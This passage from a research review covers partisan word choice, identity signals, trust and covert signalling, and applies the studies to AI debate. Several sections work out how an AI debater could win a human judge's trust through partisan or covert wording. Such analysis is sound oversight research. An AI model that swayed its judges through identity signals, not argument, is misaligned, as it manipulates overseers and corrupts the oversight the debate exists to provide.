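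### How little a near-synonym gives away

Even these modest scores overstate what a listener could learn about a real speaker. Someone who knew which way every word leans would score 100% in the experiments but would often guess a real speaker's party wrong, because both parties use these words.

The synonyms in Study 3a had average log-odds of about 0.4 in one direction or the other. If the logarithms are to base 2, as in the paper's worked example, one party uses a typical word about 1.3 times as often as the other. A listener who knew this and heard the word once would name the speaker's party correctly about 57% of the time. Now take a listener who knows the right lean for only 53% of the words, and whose mistakes are spread evenly over strong and weak ones. Her chance of naming the right party is

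*0.53 × 0.57 + 0.47 × 0.43 ≈ 0.504*

That is barely better than chance. A listener might do better with many words, but Sloman and colleagues think the effects could shrink or vanish in ordinary speech, where listeners have many other cues.

The finding that Republican words were easier to identify is also less solid than it looks. It is clearest in Study 3b, where participants correctly identified 65% of the Republican lists but only 50% of the Democratic ones. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people had heard more Republican speech, because Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress during the 2018 experiments. In *The Politics of Synonyms*, Kish (2021) reports another suggestion from Oppenheimer, that most participants were liberals and outsiders may notice a party's verbal habits more easily than its members do.

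In Study 2, by contrast, participants looking for the Democratic word did slightly better. The Study 3b result could be explained more simply by a slight bias towards answering "Republican". Participants called 65% of the Republican lists Republican, but they also called half of the Democratic lists Republican. This bias would make people seem better at spotting Republican words than Democratic ones, even if they noticed both equally. The ratings show that people could tell the two kinds of list apart to some extent, but not that they knew one party's vocabulary better.

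### Listeners also use cues that mislead them

People rely heavily on whether a word is pleasant when they guess a speaker's party. Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (2018), in *To laugh or to cry*, gave 173 people ten pairs of words, such as "useful" and "useless", and asked which word a Democrat, or a Republican, was more likely to say. Democrats credited the pleasant word to their own side, or the unpleasant one to the other, in 71% of their answers, and Republicans did so in 66%. Yet in the congressional record, the two parties barely differ in how pleasant their words are.

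This habit may explain some of the worst results in Study 2. In the House speeches, "give" and "support" leaned Republican while "deny" and "oppose" leaned Democratic, and participants usually got both pairs wrong. Just over half of the participants were Democrats, who would tend to attribute "give" and "support" to their own party.

Agreeable words alone could therefore make a speaker seem to be on the listener's side. Unlike partisan phrases such as "death tax", they might have this effect on both Democrats and Republicans.

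### Praising and blaming by description

Listeners may also infer a speaker's party from how the speaker describes other people. Earlier research found that people tend to describe their in-group's good behaviour in abstract terms, as a trait, and its bad behaviour in concrete terms, as a single event, and do the reverse for the out-group. In *Inferring Identity From Language*, Porter, Rheinschmidt-Same and Richeson (2016) ran four studies to test whether listeners can infer a speaker's group from these descriptions.

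Association for Psychological Science's *We Infer a Speaker's Social Identity from Subtle Linguistic Cues* describes one of these experiments. Participants read about a man named Peter, with a hint that he was a Democrat or a Republican. An unknown speaker then described one occasion when Peter helped someone and another when he was rude. In both versions of the helpful story, Peter reaches for the handles of a wheelchair at a ramp. One version ends "Peter is helpful" and the other ends "Peter pushes the wheelchair up the ramp." The speaker always described the rude act in the opposite style from the helpful one.

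Participants who read the version with "Peter is helpful" were more likely to think the speaker belonged to Peter's party. This held whether Peter was a Democrat or a Republican, and there was no evidence that participants' own politics affected the inference. A similar experiment using Christians instead of a political party showed the same pattern.

One of the four studies recruited 145 people and found a fairly large effect, about half a standard deviation, but later attempts to repeat it have given only weak support. Chen (2024), in *Replication of Study 3 by Porter et al. (2016, Psychological Science)*, lists an earlier attempt with 168 people that found no effect. Chen's own attempt, a student project, analysed 136 people and found an effect only when Peter was a Democrat.

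Even that result is doubtful. Chen describes a scale from 1, definitely a Democrat, to 8, definitely a Republican, but when Peter is a Democrat, the published code treats a high score as a sign that the speaker shares his party. Either the survey used a reversed scale or the effect was in the wrong direction.

If the original effect is real, abstract language may not be the cause. "Peter is helpful" also praises Peter, while the sentence about pushing the wheelchair leaves readers to judge him for themselves. Readers may have reasoned that someone who praises a Democrat is probably a Democrat. They also need to know Peter's party to make this inference, so listeners could use this signal when a debater describes politicians or their supporters, but not when the debater discusses how a tax works.

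### When the position gives the side away

Speakers in a political debate also take positions, which can reveal their party before any choice of synonym does. To measure how people read such positions, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, surveyed 508 Americans in May 2024. The sample resembled the population in age, gender, race and party. The researchers wrote 68 statements in the style of a politically opinionated person, and each respondent rated 30 of them on a 100-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Some respondents saw the statements alone, while others saw them with a label such as "A Democrat says".

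The labels hardly changed the average placements, and liberal and conservative respondents put the statements in about the same places. Individuals still disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation for a typical statement was about 20 points, more than the 16 points between "somewhat conservative" and "very conservative". They disagreed most about a statement sympathetic to the Soviet Union, which each side attributed to the other.

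People may still take a speaker's party into account. The label always matched the statement, so "A Republican says" appeared only before conservative ones. A reader who had already recognised a statement as conservative would learn little from the label. Putting a Republican label on a liberal statement would have been a better test of whether labels matter.

The labels had almost no effect on agreement either. The one significant exception was that strong Republicans disagreed more with liberal statements when the statements carried a Democratic label. This effect did not appear in the pilot study of 296 people, and with about thirty comparisons, one or two such results would be expected by chance.

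The survey cannot show whether respondents relied on content or wording, because it never expressed the same position in two vocabularies. They more likely relied on content. The statement "Abortion should be restricted by the government", from another part of the survey, contains no obvious partisan phrase, yet few Americans would attribute it to a liberal.

This limits how much a judge can learn from a debater's vocabulary. If a debater argues that Congress should abolish the estate tax, the judge can already guess which party would agree. The judge can learn more from wording when the question has no obvious partisan answer, or when a debater defends one party's position in the other party's words.

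### Charged words and near-synonyms

Two of the five pairs that people sorted best in Study 2 came from the dispute over immigration: "illegal" (Republican) and "undocumented" (Democratic), and "aliens" (Republican) and "immigrants" (Democratic). People who follow American politics have probably heard the parties argue about these words, so they don't have to work out for themselves how often each party uses them. The words in the other three pairs, "man" and "woman", "father" and "mother", and "freedom" and "democracy", differ in meaning, and participants may have chosen by what they think each party stands for.

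Some of the synonyms in Study 3a had political associations too. Participants rated "walls" as significantly more Republican than "barriers", and Sloman and colleagues suspect that they learned the difference from Donald Trump's promise to "build the wall" on the Mexican border. Ratings for seven other pairs also differed significantly in the right direction, including some pairs with no obvious link to a slogan, such as "complete" (Republican) and "comprehensive" (Democratic). Ratings for three pairs differed significantly in the wrong direction, including "principles" (Republican) and "values" (Democratic), and the remaining 14 pairs showed no clear difference.

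None of these experiments tested "death tax". As Kish notes, the researchers left out politically charged pairs of that kind, and their method handled only single words. Listeners would probably recognise "death tax" much more easily than "monetary", because politicians and journalists have discussed the name openly for decades, but this is an inference from a few words about immigration and a famous wall.

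A debater could avoid the opponent's objections by using near-synonyms instead of charged phrases, but most human judges would then miss the signal too.

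## Does wording that matches the listener's side make a speaker more trusted?

A listener who hears "undocumented immigrants" may guess that the speaker is a Democrat, but she won't necessarily trust the speaker more if she is a Democrat herself, or less if she is a Republican. *Partisan language in a polarized world* (Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) used two experiments with 1,121 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans to test whether partisan wording affects trust in this way.

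### One event in three wordings

The first experiment used public statements by fictional people about contentious political events. According to PsyPost's *More biased, more trustworthy*, the statement about each event had three versions. In one example, a change to the voting rules would "expand voting rights" (liberal), "reduce election security" (conservative) or "expand mail-in voting" (neutral). Beside each statement, participants read a detailed factual account of the event, which the researchers told them to treat as completely accurate, so they knew what had happened whichever wording they read.

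Participants rated how trustworthy, moral and open-minded the speaker seemed and how much criticism the speaker deserved. They also said how interested they would be in discussing politics with the speaker, and guessed the speaker's party.

Speakers who used the wording of a participant's own side came across as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used neutral wording. Participants trusted speakers who used the other side's wording far less than those who used neutral wording. They also saw these speakers as less moral, more closed-minded and more deserving of criticism, and were much less interested in talking politics with them.

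Neutral wording was the best way to earn trust from both parties at once, as Walker told PsyPost. This suggests that partisan wording loses more trust with the out-group than it gains with the in-group. Let *g* be the trust a speaker gains with each in-group listener by replacing neutral wording with partisan wording, and *l* the trust lost with each out-group listener. If a share *p* of the audience belongs to the in-group, average trust rises only when

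*p·g > (1 − p)·l*, which means *p > l / (g + l)*

If *l* were twice *g*, for example, more than two-thirds of the audience would have to be on the speaker's side.

When an AI debater faces one judge and knows the judge's party, *p* is 1, so matching the judge's wording helps however large *l* is. On a panel that decides by majority vote, *l* matters less than it does for average trust, because a judge who strongly dislikes the wording still has only one vote.

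A judge in an AI debate will usually have heard the main facts from both debaters. Knowing the facts may not do much to keep wording from affecting her trust, since wording changed trust in the first experiment even though everyone had a factual account. The experiment had no group without the account, so it can't show whether the account made the effect smaller.

### Slanted descriptions and lies

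The second experiment measured opinions of the events instead of the speakers. Participants read the same kinds of description and said how much they agreed with the actions described. Some also received detailed information. When the wording matched participants' own politics, their opinions became more extreme, which moved Democrats and Republicans further apart. The extra detail weakened this framing effect but did not remove it.

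Walker had already found a similar pattern with euphemisms, which replace a harsh term with a milder one. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,906 US residents in which people judged actions more favourably when a description used an agreeable term such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of a disagreeable one such as "torture". A detailed account of the action again reduced the effect without eliminating it.

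Participants considered both the mild and the harsh descriptions largely truthful and did not regard them as lies. They also rated people who used such descriptions as more trustworthy and moral than liars. This does not show that they would judge a speaker who slants a description as favorably as one who speaks neutrally.

Whether partisan wording hurts a speaker's reputation seems to depend on the audience. In *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, a thesis reporting eight experiments with 4,828 participants, Walker (2023) showed partisans phrases from the euphemism research, such as "expand voting rights". Readers on the matching side judged the speaker more favorably for the slant, while readers on the other side judged the speaker untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded.

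Slanted descriptions are awkward for AI debate, which relies on debaters refuting each other's lies. "Expand voting rights" contains no plain falsehood to refute. The opposing debater can still call the phrase slanted, but a judge who agrees with the slant may think it the most accurate of the three descriptions.

### Did readers trust the speaker's party or the speaker's opinion?

A Democrat might trust someone who says that new voting rules "expand voting rights" because she infers that the speaker is a fellow Democrat. Or she might already believe that the rules expand voting rights and trust the speaker for getting it right, without thinking about party. The phrase's identity signal causes her trust only in the first case.

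Both explanations predict the order that Walker and colleagues found, with wording from the reader's own side first, neutral wording second and wording from the other side last. Agreement is also hard to rule out because the phrases they used, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", are different claims about what the new rules achieve. Participants read a factual account of what had changed, but they still had to decide whether the change helped voters or put elections at risk.

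Participants' guesses about a speaker's party give some support to the identity explanation. The more strongly they believed that the speaker belonged to their own party, the better they rated the speaker. But this link would appear even if the guess had no effect on trust.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the readers agree with a statement and half disagree. Those who agree rate their trust in the speaker at 6 out of 7, and those who disagree rate it at 3, whatever party they think the speaker belongs to. Suppose also that 80% of those who agree guess that the speaker shares their party, compared with 30% of those who disagree. Average trust is then about 5.2 among readers who guess a shared party and 3.7 among the rest, a gap of 1.5 points that comes entirely from agreement.

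Trust could also affect the listener's guess about which side a speaker is on. People tend to attribute pleasant words to their own party, and a listener who likes a speaker may likewise assume that they are on the same side.

Recognising a shared group may not be enough to make people like a speaker. The Association for Psychological Science reports that, in the experiments on descriptions of Peter, there was only a trend for readers' own affiliations to influence whether they liked the speaker, which is weak evidence either way.

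### The same dispute about parties and policies

Political scientists similarly disagree about why Republicans and Democrats dislike each other. Some attribute the dislike to party identity itself, and others to the policies that people associate with each party.

Dias and Lelkes (2021), in *The Nature of Affective Polarization*, argue that identity is the main cause of affective polarization. They began with a representative survey, which showed that the parties hold easily distinguishable positions on the issues used in earlier studies. An experiment that reveals a stranger's position on one of these issues therefore also lets participants guess the stranger's party.

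In four further experiments, participants rated people based on short descriptions. Some descriptions included a position that participants would associate with a party, and others included a position with no such association. When participants knew a person's position on a party-linked issue, the person's stated party made almost no further difference to how they felt about that person. A position without a party link reduced the effect of the stated party by only about a third.

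Dias and Lelkes then took positions with no party link and randomly tied them to one of the parties. These positions affected ratings in the same way as the familiar partisan ones. Their content had not changed, so disagreement with it cannot explain the difference. The same approach could work for words.

Orr, Fowler and Huber (2023), in *Is affective polarization driven by identity, loyalty, or substance?*, doubt that earlier studies isolated the effect of identity. They show that people who cared only about policy agreement would have produced the same results. A party label leads people to expect certain policies, and a policy leads them to expect a certain party, so it is hard to change one belief without changing the other. When policy agreement and party loyalty conflicted, partisans cared much more about policy agreement.

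Some other experiments also support the policy explanation. According to the Polarization Research Lab, Orr and Huber earlier asked people to seat guests at a friend's wedding so that everyone would have a good time. When participants could see guests' policy views, demand for information about guests' parties fell by 30%. The results of *Policy over party*, a survey experiment that randomly assigned candidates' parties and ideologies, also fitted the policy explanation better.

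The two sides disagree mainly about what party identity adds to the effect of policy views, and less about the size of that effect. Even Dias and Lelkes found that policy views had a larger total effect than party on how warmly participants felt towards a person, and a comparable effect on how socially close they wanted to be to that person. Since "expand voting rights" expresses an opinion about the event that participants were judging, agreement with that opinion probably explains a good part of the trust gained by speakers who used the phrase, but it is unknown how much is left for the identity signal to explain.

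Knowing a speaker's party can also change what listeners take a sentence to mean. *Republicans and Democrats process the implied meanings of Trump and Harris differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that attributed the same statement to different politicians. Listeners were more likely to pick up an implied meaning when they shared the politician's party. A judge who infers a speaker's party might therefore understand an argument differently before she decides whether to agree with it.

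### Politically correct language

Research on politically correct language comes closer to separating the effect of guessing a speaker's party from other causes, because listeners in some of the experiments already knew the speaker's politics. *Tell It Like It Is* (Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino, 2020) defines political correctness as using language or behaviour to seem sensitive to other people's feelings, especially those of disadvantaged people. It focuses on labels for groups, such as "undocumented immigrants" and "illegals".

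Politically incorrect labels generally made speakers seem colder but more authentic, with authenticity measured mainly by how well speakers seemed to resist other people's influence.

In a follow-up experiment with 430 people, some participants heard a conservative politician speak and others only read the politician's biography. On a seven-point scale, the politician's warmth rating averaged 4.30 after politically correct language, 3.96 after the biography alone and 3.65 after politically incorrect language. The effect of language on warmth still depended on the listener's ideology. Rosenblum and colleagues conclude that guesses about the speaker's ideology do not explain why liberals and conservatives react differently, since everyone could tell the speaker was conservative.

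That conclusion is too strong. In the experiment that this one followed up, listeners expected politicians who used politically correct language to support more liberal positions in future, even though every politician had just expressed a fairly conservative opinion. So a liberal could know that a speaker was conservative and still infer from his wording that he was closer to her than most conservatives are.

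Another experiment, with 801 people, tested whether reactions depend on which group a speaker is talking about. Each participant read a politician's call for a "national conversation" about one of six groups. In an earlier survey, liberals had felt most sympathy for undocumented immigrants, LGBTQ people and supporters of abortion rights, while conservatives had felt most for religious Christians, poor white people and opponents of abortion. Versions about the same group differed only in the label, so some called poor white people "white trash", for instance. The table gives the originally published averages.

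| Group spoken of | Readers | Warmth: politically correct label | Warmth: politically incorrect label | Open to influence: politically correct label | Open to influence: politically incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by liberals | Liberal | 4.44 | 3.22 | 4.38 | 3.68 |
| Favoured by liberals | Conservative | 4.80 | 3.56 | 4.43 | 3.52 |
| Favoured by conservatives | Liberal | 4.05 | 3.48 | 4.09 | 3.15 |
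| Favoured by conservatives | Conservative | 4.17 | 2.96 | 3.89 | 3.73 |

When a politician insulted a group that conservatives favour, conservatives lowered their ratings of his warmth about twice as much as liberals did. Liberals thought the insult made him more authentic, as measured by lower scores for openness to influence, while conservatives saw little difference.

The averages only partly support Rosenblum and colleagues' description of this as a reversal of the usual pattern, because liberals and conservatives reacted almost identically when the insult was aimed at a group that liberals favour. Behavioral Scientist's *Reactions to Political Correctness Are Not Inherently Partisan* reports that only people who called themselves very liberal or very conservative diverged, while moderates on both sides largely agreed.

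These results also suggest that wording could affect trust by offending the listener. A conservative who dislikes hearing "white trash" may have inferred that the speaker is a liberal, or she may simply object to an insult aimed at people she cares about. If the insult alone is enough, a debater could lose a judge's goodwill without revealing anything about party.

Politically correct wording can also make a speaker seem warmer to people who disagree. In another experiment, 358 participants read two statements by the same person that took the same position on transgender rights, immigration or abortion, one in politically correct language and one in politically incorrect language. The politically correct version made the speaker seem about 1.3 points warmer to participants who disagreed with the position and about 1 point warmer to those who agreed. Agreement had a larger effect, of about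 1.6 points, although the researchers could only measure participants' opinions, not assign them at random.

When participants then chose a senator to argue for the position, 80% picked the one who had used politically correct language. A debater who wants a mixed panel to like them might therefore do better with courteous labels than with either party's slogans.

Rosenblum and colleagues also tested live debates. They paired 972 people who disagreed about federal funding for historically Black churches and had them argue by text for 15 minutes. They told one person in each pair to use either politically correct or politically incorrect language. The other person, who received no such instructions, reported being slightly more persuaded by a politically correct partner (originally published averages of 2.33 against 2.00 on a seven-point scale).

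The labels may not have caused that difference. The instructions for politically incorrect language also invited people to call their partner a "bigot" or a "snowflake", and few people would expect insults to win an argument. The listener was also the speaker's opponent, unlike the judge in an AI debate, who listens to two other parties.

After doubts arose about data in other work by Gino, her co-authors checked this paper. They state on Many Co-Authors' *Living #20* that Gino neither collected nor analysed the data, and that they found the raw data for every study. They corrected errors in two experiments, on the six groups and on live debates, and report that no result gained or lost statistical significance.

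### An experiment that would isolate the identity signal

PsyPost quotes Walker as saying that the study was limited because participants lacked information about the speakers, and that knowing a speaker's leanings might reduce the influence of partisan rhetoric.

But if wording still affected trust when readers knew the speaker's party, agreement would be only one possible reason. A known Democrat who says "reduce election security" may seem disloyal to her party, and Dias and Lelkes found that disloyal positions affected how people felt especially strongly. She may also seem more conservative than other Democrats, as in the experiments on politically correct language. Stating the speaker's party therefore doesn't remove all of the identity signal in her wording.

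A better control would use two words that say the same thing and teach participants which party uses each. Researchers have already studied group-specific words in a simpler setting. In the four experiments in *Signaling social identity in referential communication*, speakers who wanted to signal their affiliation favoured terms specific to their group. For the question of trust, the experiment could go as follows:

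1. Invent a bill and give it two equally dull names, such as "the Harlan bill" and "the Mercer bill".
2. Show participants a series of short statements by politicians whose parties are visible. For a random half of the participants, Republicans always say "Harlan" and Democrats always say "Mercer". Reverse this for the other half.
3. Show everyone a new statement about the bill by a speaker whose party is hidden, using one of the names.
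4. Ask participants how far they trust the speaker, and ask a random half of them to guess the speaker's party as well. Leaving the others unasked would show whether the question itself makes people think about party.

If some Republicans had learned that "Harlan" is the Republican name and others had learned that it is the Democratic name, both groups would read the same final statement. Any average difference in trust between them would come from what they had learned about the name. Agreement with the statement could not explain the difference, unless the learned association had first changed how they understood the statement.

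The result would also give a rough estimate of how much participants' inferences about the speaker's party contributed to the trust that Walker and colleagues observed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hearing the in-group's name for the bill made participants one point more confident that the speaker shared their party and raised trust by 0.2 points. If "expand voting rights" raised that confidence by two points and trust by one point, the inference about party would account for about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points of the increase in trust. The other 0.6 points would most likely come from agreement. This calculation assumes that each extra point of confidence adds the same amount of trust.

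Orr and colleagues could still object that participants who infer a shared party also infer shared opinions on other issues, and that these opinions produce the trust. Dias and Lelkes tested a related idea and found that the effect of disloyal positions did not come from inferences about other policy views. The distinction matters little for AI debate, because in either case a name that adds nothing to the argument would have made the judge trust the debater more.

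Any such advantage might fade if judges could learn which debaters are reliable. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), participants at first showed a partisan bias in how they used information. With outside feedback, they overcame this bias and learned to trust credible sources regardless of party. Learning was harder when the sources' reliability was more uncertain. A judge deciding whether Congress should abolish the estate tax would not get such feedback.

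## Covert and costly signals: when it pays to be understood by one side only

Partisan wording seems to lose a speaker more trust with the other side than it gains with their own. A signal that only the speaker's own side recognised could keep the gain and avoid the loss. *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (van der Does, Galesic and colleagues, 2022) describes several likely examples among tweets from 9 November 2016, the day after Donald Trump won the presidency. These tweets included the words "remember that scene" and mentioned a film. A reader who knew the film and was unhappy about the election could see what the tweet meant, while another reader would see a remark about a film.

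### When hiding your side helps

Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, built a mathematical model of when covert signals should spread. In the model's one large population, only some pairs of people are similar enough to work together especially well. Each person first sends an overt or covert signal. An overt signal reaches a share *R* of everyone and shows them whether the sender is like them. A covert signal reaches a smaller share *r* of similar people, and dissimilar people never notice it.

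Listeners then like the sender, dislike the sender or stay neutral. If people can choose their partners, overt signals always do better, because they help similar people find each other. If people have to work with whoever is there, like two students assigned to the same project, a partner's dislike makes the work harder. Covert signals can do better in this case because they don't reveal differences.

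Whether they do depends on how listeners treat someone they know nothing about. Let *s* be the share of people who are similar to the sender, and *α* the share of listeners who dislike anyone who hasn't shown that they are similar. An overt signaller earns dislike from the dissimilar people who receive the signal, *R(1 − s)*, and from suspicious people who miss it, *α(1 − R)*. A covert signaller earns it from every suspicious person who doesn't recognise a similarity, *α(1 − rs)*. The covert signaller is better off when

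*α < (1 − s) / (1 − (r/R)·s)*

If half the population is similar to the sender and a covert signal reaches those similar people half as often as an overt one, covert signals do better than overt ones as long as fewer than two-thirds of listeners are suspicious by default.

A debater cannot choose its judge, so AI debate is closer to the case of the two students. Overt signals would still work better with a judge who distrusts every debater until it proves it is on her side. Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, add that covert signals should be more common among "invisible" minorities, whose members rarely meet each other by chance.

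### Finding tweets that only one side understands

Covert signals are hard to study because researchers outside the group may miss them too. Van der Does and colleagues therefore compared how different groups read the same tweets. They took 5,215 tweets from politically engaged accounts in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election and recruited 1,992 raters from the far left, moderate left, moderate right and far right. Each rater saw 50 tweets and, for each one, guessed the author's politics on a seven-point scale or answered "not political". They then said how negatively they felt about the tweet and how offensive people like themselves would find it.

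A tweet counted as covert if in-group and out-group raters read it very differently. The researchers mostly looked for this gap between committed partisans and moderates. For example, far-left raters had to recognise a covert left-wing tweet as political, while moderates had to see no clear lean in it and not dislike it. A tweet counted as overt if all the groups recognised its side and people on the left and right felt very differently about it. The researchers used their own judgement to pick 20 covert and 20 overt tweets per side from a shortlist of 164. They later reclassified two right-wing covert tweets that they had included by mistake.

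This method does not guarantee that the other side will miss a covert tweet. The researchers expected extreme partisans to be alert to their opponents' signals and hard to fool. About half the participants in the experiment that followed were extreme partisans.

In that experiment, 481 participants first said whether they liked or disliked each of the 80 tweets, then chose which of their own side's 40 tweets to share with an audience of ten other participants. They earned 1 cent for each audience member who had liked most of the shared tweets and lost money for each one who had disliked most of them. Over eight rounds, the loss was either half a cent or a full cent, and the audience included one, four, six or nine out-group members. For some participants the out-group was the opposing political side, and for the rest it was more radical or more moderate people on their own side.

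People on the opposing side disliked covert tweets less often than overt ones, but they still disliked many of them. The speaker's own side also liked covert tweets less often.

### The share of opponents at which covertness pays

To work out when that trade is worthwhile, van der Does and colleagues wrote down what a speaker can expect to earn from each kind of signal:

*W(overt) = w + R·[(1 − d)·n·b − d·n·c]*

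*W(covert) = w + r(in)·(1 − d)·n·b − r(out)·d·n·c*

Here *w* is the speaker's baseline payoff, *n* is the number of listeners and *d* is the share who belong to the out-group. Each like adds *b* to the payoff and each dislike subtracts *c*. Every listener recognises an overt signal with probability *R*. In-group listeners recognise a covert signal with probability *r(in)*, and out-group listeners with the lower probability *r(out)*. Listeners like the signal if they recognise a similarity, dislike it if they recognise a difference, and otherwise do nothing.

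Subtracting one formula from the other shows that covert signals earn more when

*(R − r(out))·d·c > (R − r(in))·(1 − d)·b*

The left side is the harm from dislikes that a speaker avoids by being covert, and the right side is the benefit from likes that the speaker gives up. The researchers estimated *R* at 0.8, *r(in)* at 0.6 and *r(out)* at 0.5 from the reactions in the experiment, so the condition becomes 0.3·*d·c* > 0.2·(1 − *d*)·*b*. If a dislike hurts the speaker as much as a like helps, covert signals serve the speaker better once opponents make up over 40% of the audience. If a dislike hurts half as much, the threshold rises to about 57%.

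A speaker can also say nothing and earn just *w*. A covert signal beats silence only when 0.6·(1 − *d*)·*b* > 0.5·*d·c*, so opponents must make up less than about 55% of the audience at the higher cost, or 71% at the lower one. Covert signals are the best of the three options only when the share of opponents is between 40% and 55% at the higher cost, or between 57% and 71% at the lower one. The table shows the expected gain or loss in cents compared with silence, calculated from the formulas for the audiences in the experiment.

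| Out-group members in ten | Overt, dislike costs 1 cent | Covert, dislike costs 1 cent | Overt, dislike costs ½ cent | Covert, dislike costs ½ cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.40 | 4.90 | 6.80 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 2.60 |
| 6 | −1.60 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 9 | −6.40 | −3.90 | −2.80 | −1.65 |

The range is narrow because opponents react to covert tweets nearly as often as allies do. If opponents never noticed them, as the earlier theory assumed, covert signals would beat silence in any audience with at least one ally. They would also beat overt signals once opponents exceeded 20% of the audience at the higher cost, or about 33% at the lower one. If opponents noticed them as often as allies did, a covert signal would be a weaker overt one, and either speaking openly or staying silent would always be at least as good. Smaldino and colleagues had noted that a "quiet" strategy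 might spread if outsiders sometimes detected covert signals.

Opponents also have a reason to learn each other's codes. *Dynamics of covert signaling* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2024) presents another model, in which this can lead to three outcomes, depending on how risky and costly detection is. Signals may become permanent conventions, new ones may keep replacing those the out-group has learned, or informative signals may never emerge. "Let's go Brandon" began as a coded insult to Joe Biden but soon became familiar to nearly everyone who followed politics.

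### What the participants did

Participants changed their behavior in the direction the formulas predict. When the audience had nine opponents instead of one, participants shared about 5.4 fewer tweets per round, mostly by dropping overt ones, and a larger proportion of the tweets they shared were covert. The estimated effect on covert tweets was small, about 0.73 tweets per round (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99). Participants who adjusted in the predicted way earned higher bonuses, although nobody received feedback between rounds.

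The cost of a dislike made no clear difference, perhaps because it had little effect on which kind of signal was better. In the table, the better signal is the same at both costs, except that the two kinds tie at the higher cost when there are four opponents. The stakes were also small, since the higher cost could add at most 20 cents to a participant's losses, compared with basic pay of $3.40.

When the out-group came from the participant's own side, its size had no effect on the use of covert tweets. The data were about 43 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The tweets mostly attacked the other party, so participants may have seen little risk in showing them to moderates or radicals on their own side. A message can also be open about one identity and covert about another. *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies* models signals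 that let members of a small group recognise each other while the larger group notices only the identity they all share. A tweet attacking Republicans could work like this if it openly sided with the Democrats and also carried a message that only the far left would recognise.

The experiment is limited as evidence about word choice in two ways. The covert and overt tweets differed in content as well as wording, so opponents may have disliked an opinion without recognising a signal. The estimate of 0.5 for *r(out)* is therefore a rate of dislike, and the rate of recognition may be lower. Participants may also have chosen whatever they expected to earn the most, without wanting to express an identity. Evidence from Twitter avoids the second problem. Among politically engaged users, those whose followers were less engaged posted a higher proportion of covert political tweets, as the theory predicts,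 though these users may have differed in other ways.

### One judge whose politics are uncertain

The formulas also apply to a debater who faces a single judge and doesn't know her politics. In this case, *n* is 1 and *d* is the probability that she belongs to the out-group. *b* and *c* are measured in the debater's chance of winning instead of cents, with *b* the gain from a favourable reaction and *c* the loss from an unfavourable one. If *b* and *c* are equal, overt signals work best when the debater is more than 60% confident that the judge is on the side it is signalling. If it is a little less confident, covert signals work better.

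This reading assumes that the debater cares about its average result over many debates, because any one judge will either react or not. It treats every judge as being on one side or the other, although many people are independents. It also assumes that rates measured on politically engaged Twitter users hold for judges, but a judge who cares about accuracy might react much less than someone scrolling through tweets. Finally, it assumes that a judge's reaction to the signal simply adds to her reaction to the argument.

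Participants could share only their own side's tweets. A speaker who could sound like either party would pick the one the judge was more likely to support, so *d* would never exceed 50%. Covert signals would then be the best choice only when *d* was between 40% and 50%, where the speaker had almost no idea of the judge's politics. If an unfavourable reaction lost the speaker half as much as a favourable one gained, covert signals would never be the best choice.

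Covert wording might still appeal to a debater because it is easier to deny. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a "loophole" theory, in which a speaker who stays vague can take back an implied meaning if someone openly challenges it. An opposing debater has good reason to challenge it, and the judge would then have to decide what the speaker intended. *Communication and deniability* suggests that listeners may avoid arguments about intentions, since speakers can always claim to know their own best. The payoff formulas omit these effects because they hold recognition rates fixed whatever the listener thinks of the speaker's motives.

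### Signals that work because they offend

Some politicians want the other side to recognise and resent their signals. Mehmet Oz, a television doctor, used rhetoric that seemed likely to put off moderate voters when he ran for the Senate in Pennsylvania as a Republican in 2022. The researcher Nicholas Buttrick wondered why someone so experienced in the media would do this (Dolan, 2025, *Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests*).

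Buttrick's answer draws on the theory of costly signals. Voters cannot see whether a candidate will compromise with the other party once elected, and any candidate can promise not to. Suppose that winning the base's trust is worth *V* to a candidate, and that offending Democrats costs a committed partisan *k₁* and a would-be dealmaker *k₂*. If

*k₁ < V < k₂*

only the committed partisan gains by offending them, so voters can believe the signal. The dealmaker loses more because he needs Democrats to work with him later. In Buttrick's account, Oz also made himself so unpopular with Democrats that he could not have compromised with them even if he had wanted to. The offensive language was credible because it closed off cooperation.

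*Love Him for the Enemies He Has Made* (Okada and Buttrick, 2025) tested this idea in three preregistered experiments with 1,742 American conservatives. Participants read social media posts by fictional Republican candidates. Some posts were inflammatory pro-gun messages, while others were civil and often offered "thoughts and prayers" after a mass shooting.

In the first experiment, participants thought the inflammatory candidates were less willing to compromise, especially if they expected the post to anger liberals. The post's tone affected their judgements more than the candidate's background, which was either typically Republican or more liberal. The second experiment measured how participants felt about Democratic politicians. Participants with a stronger dislike of them tended to trust the inflammatory candidate and be willing to vote for him, while those with neutral or warm feelings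 preferred the civil one.

These comparisons changed the message as well as the tone, since a post that offers prayers takes a weaker stand on guns than one that attacks gun control. The third experiment fixed this by having both candidates strongly oppose gun control, one in inflammatory language and the other in civil language. Participants again saw the inflammatory candidate as less willing to compromise, but on average they trusted him less and were less likely to say they would vote for him.

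There is good evidence that offensive language signals an unwillingness to compromise, and weaker evidence that it wins trust. The gain in trust appears among conservatives who strongly dislike Democrats, and some of it in the first two experiments may have come from agreement with the stronger position. The experiments also did not test whether voters consider what a candidate stands to lose by using such language, and voters might just enjoy seeing opponents offended.

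### What a signal is worth when it costs nothing

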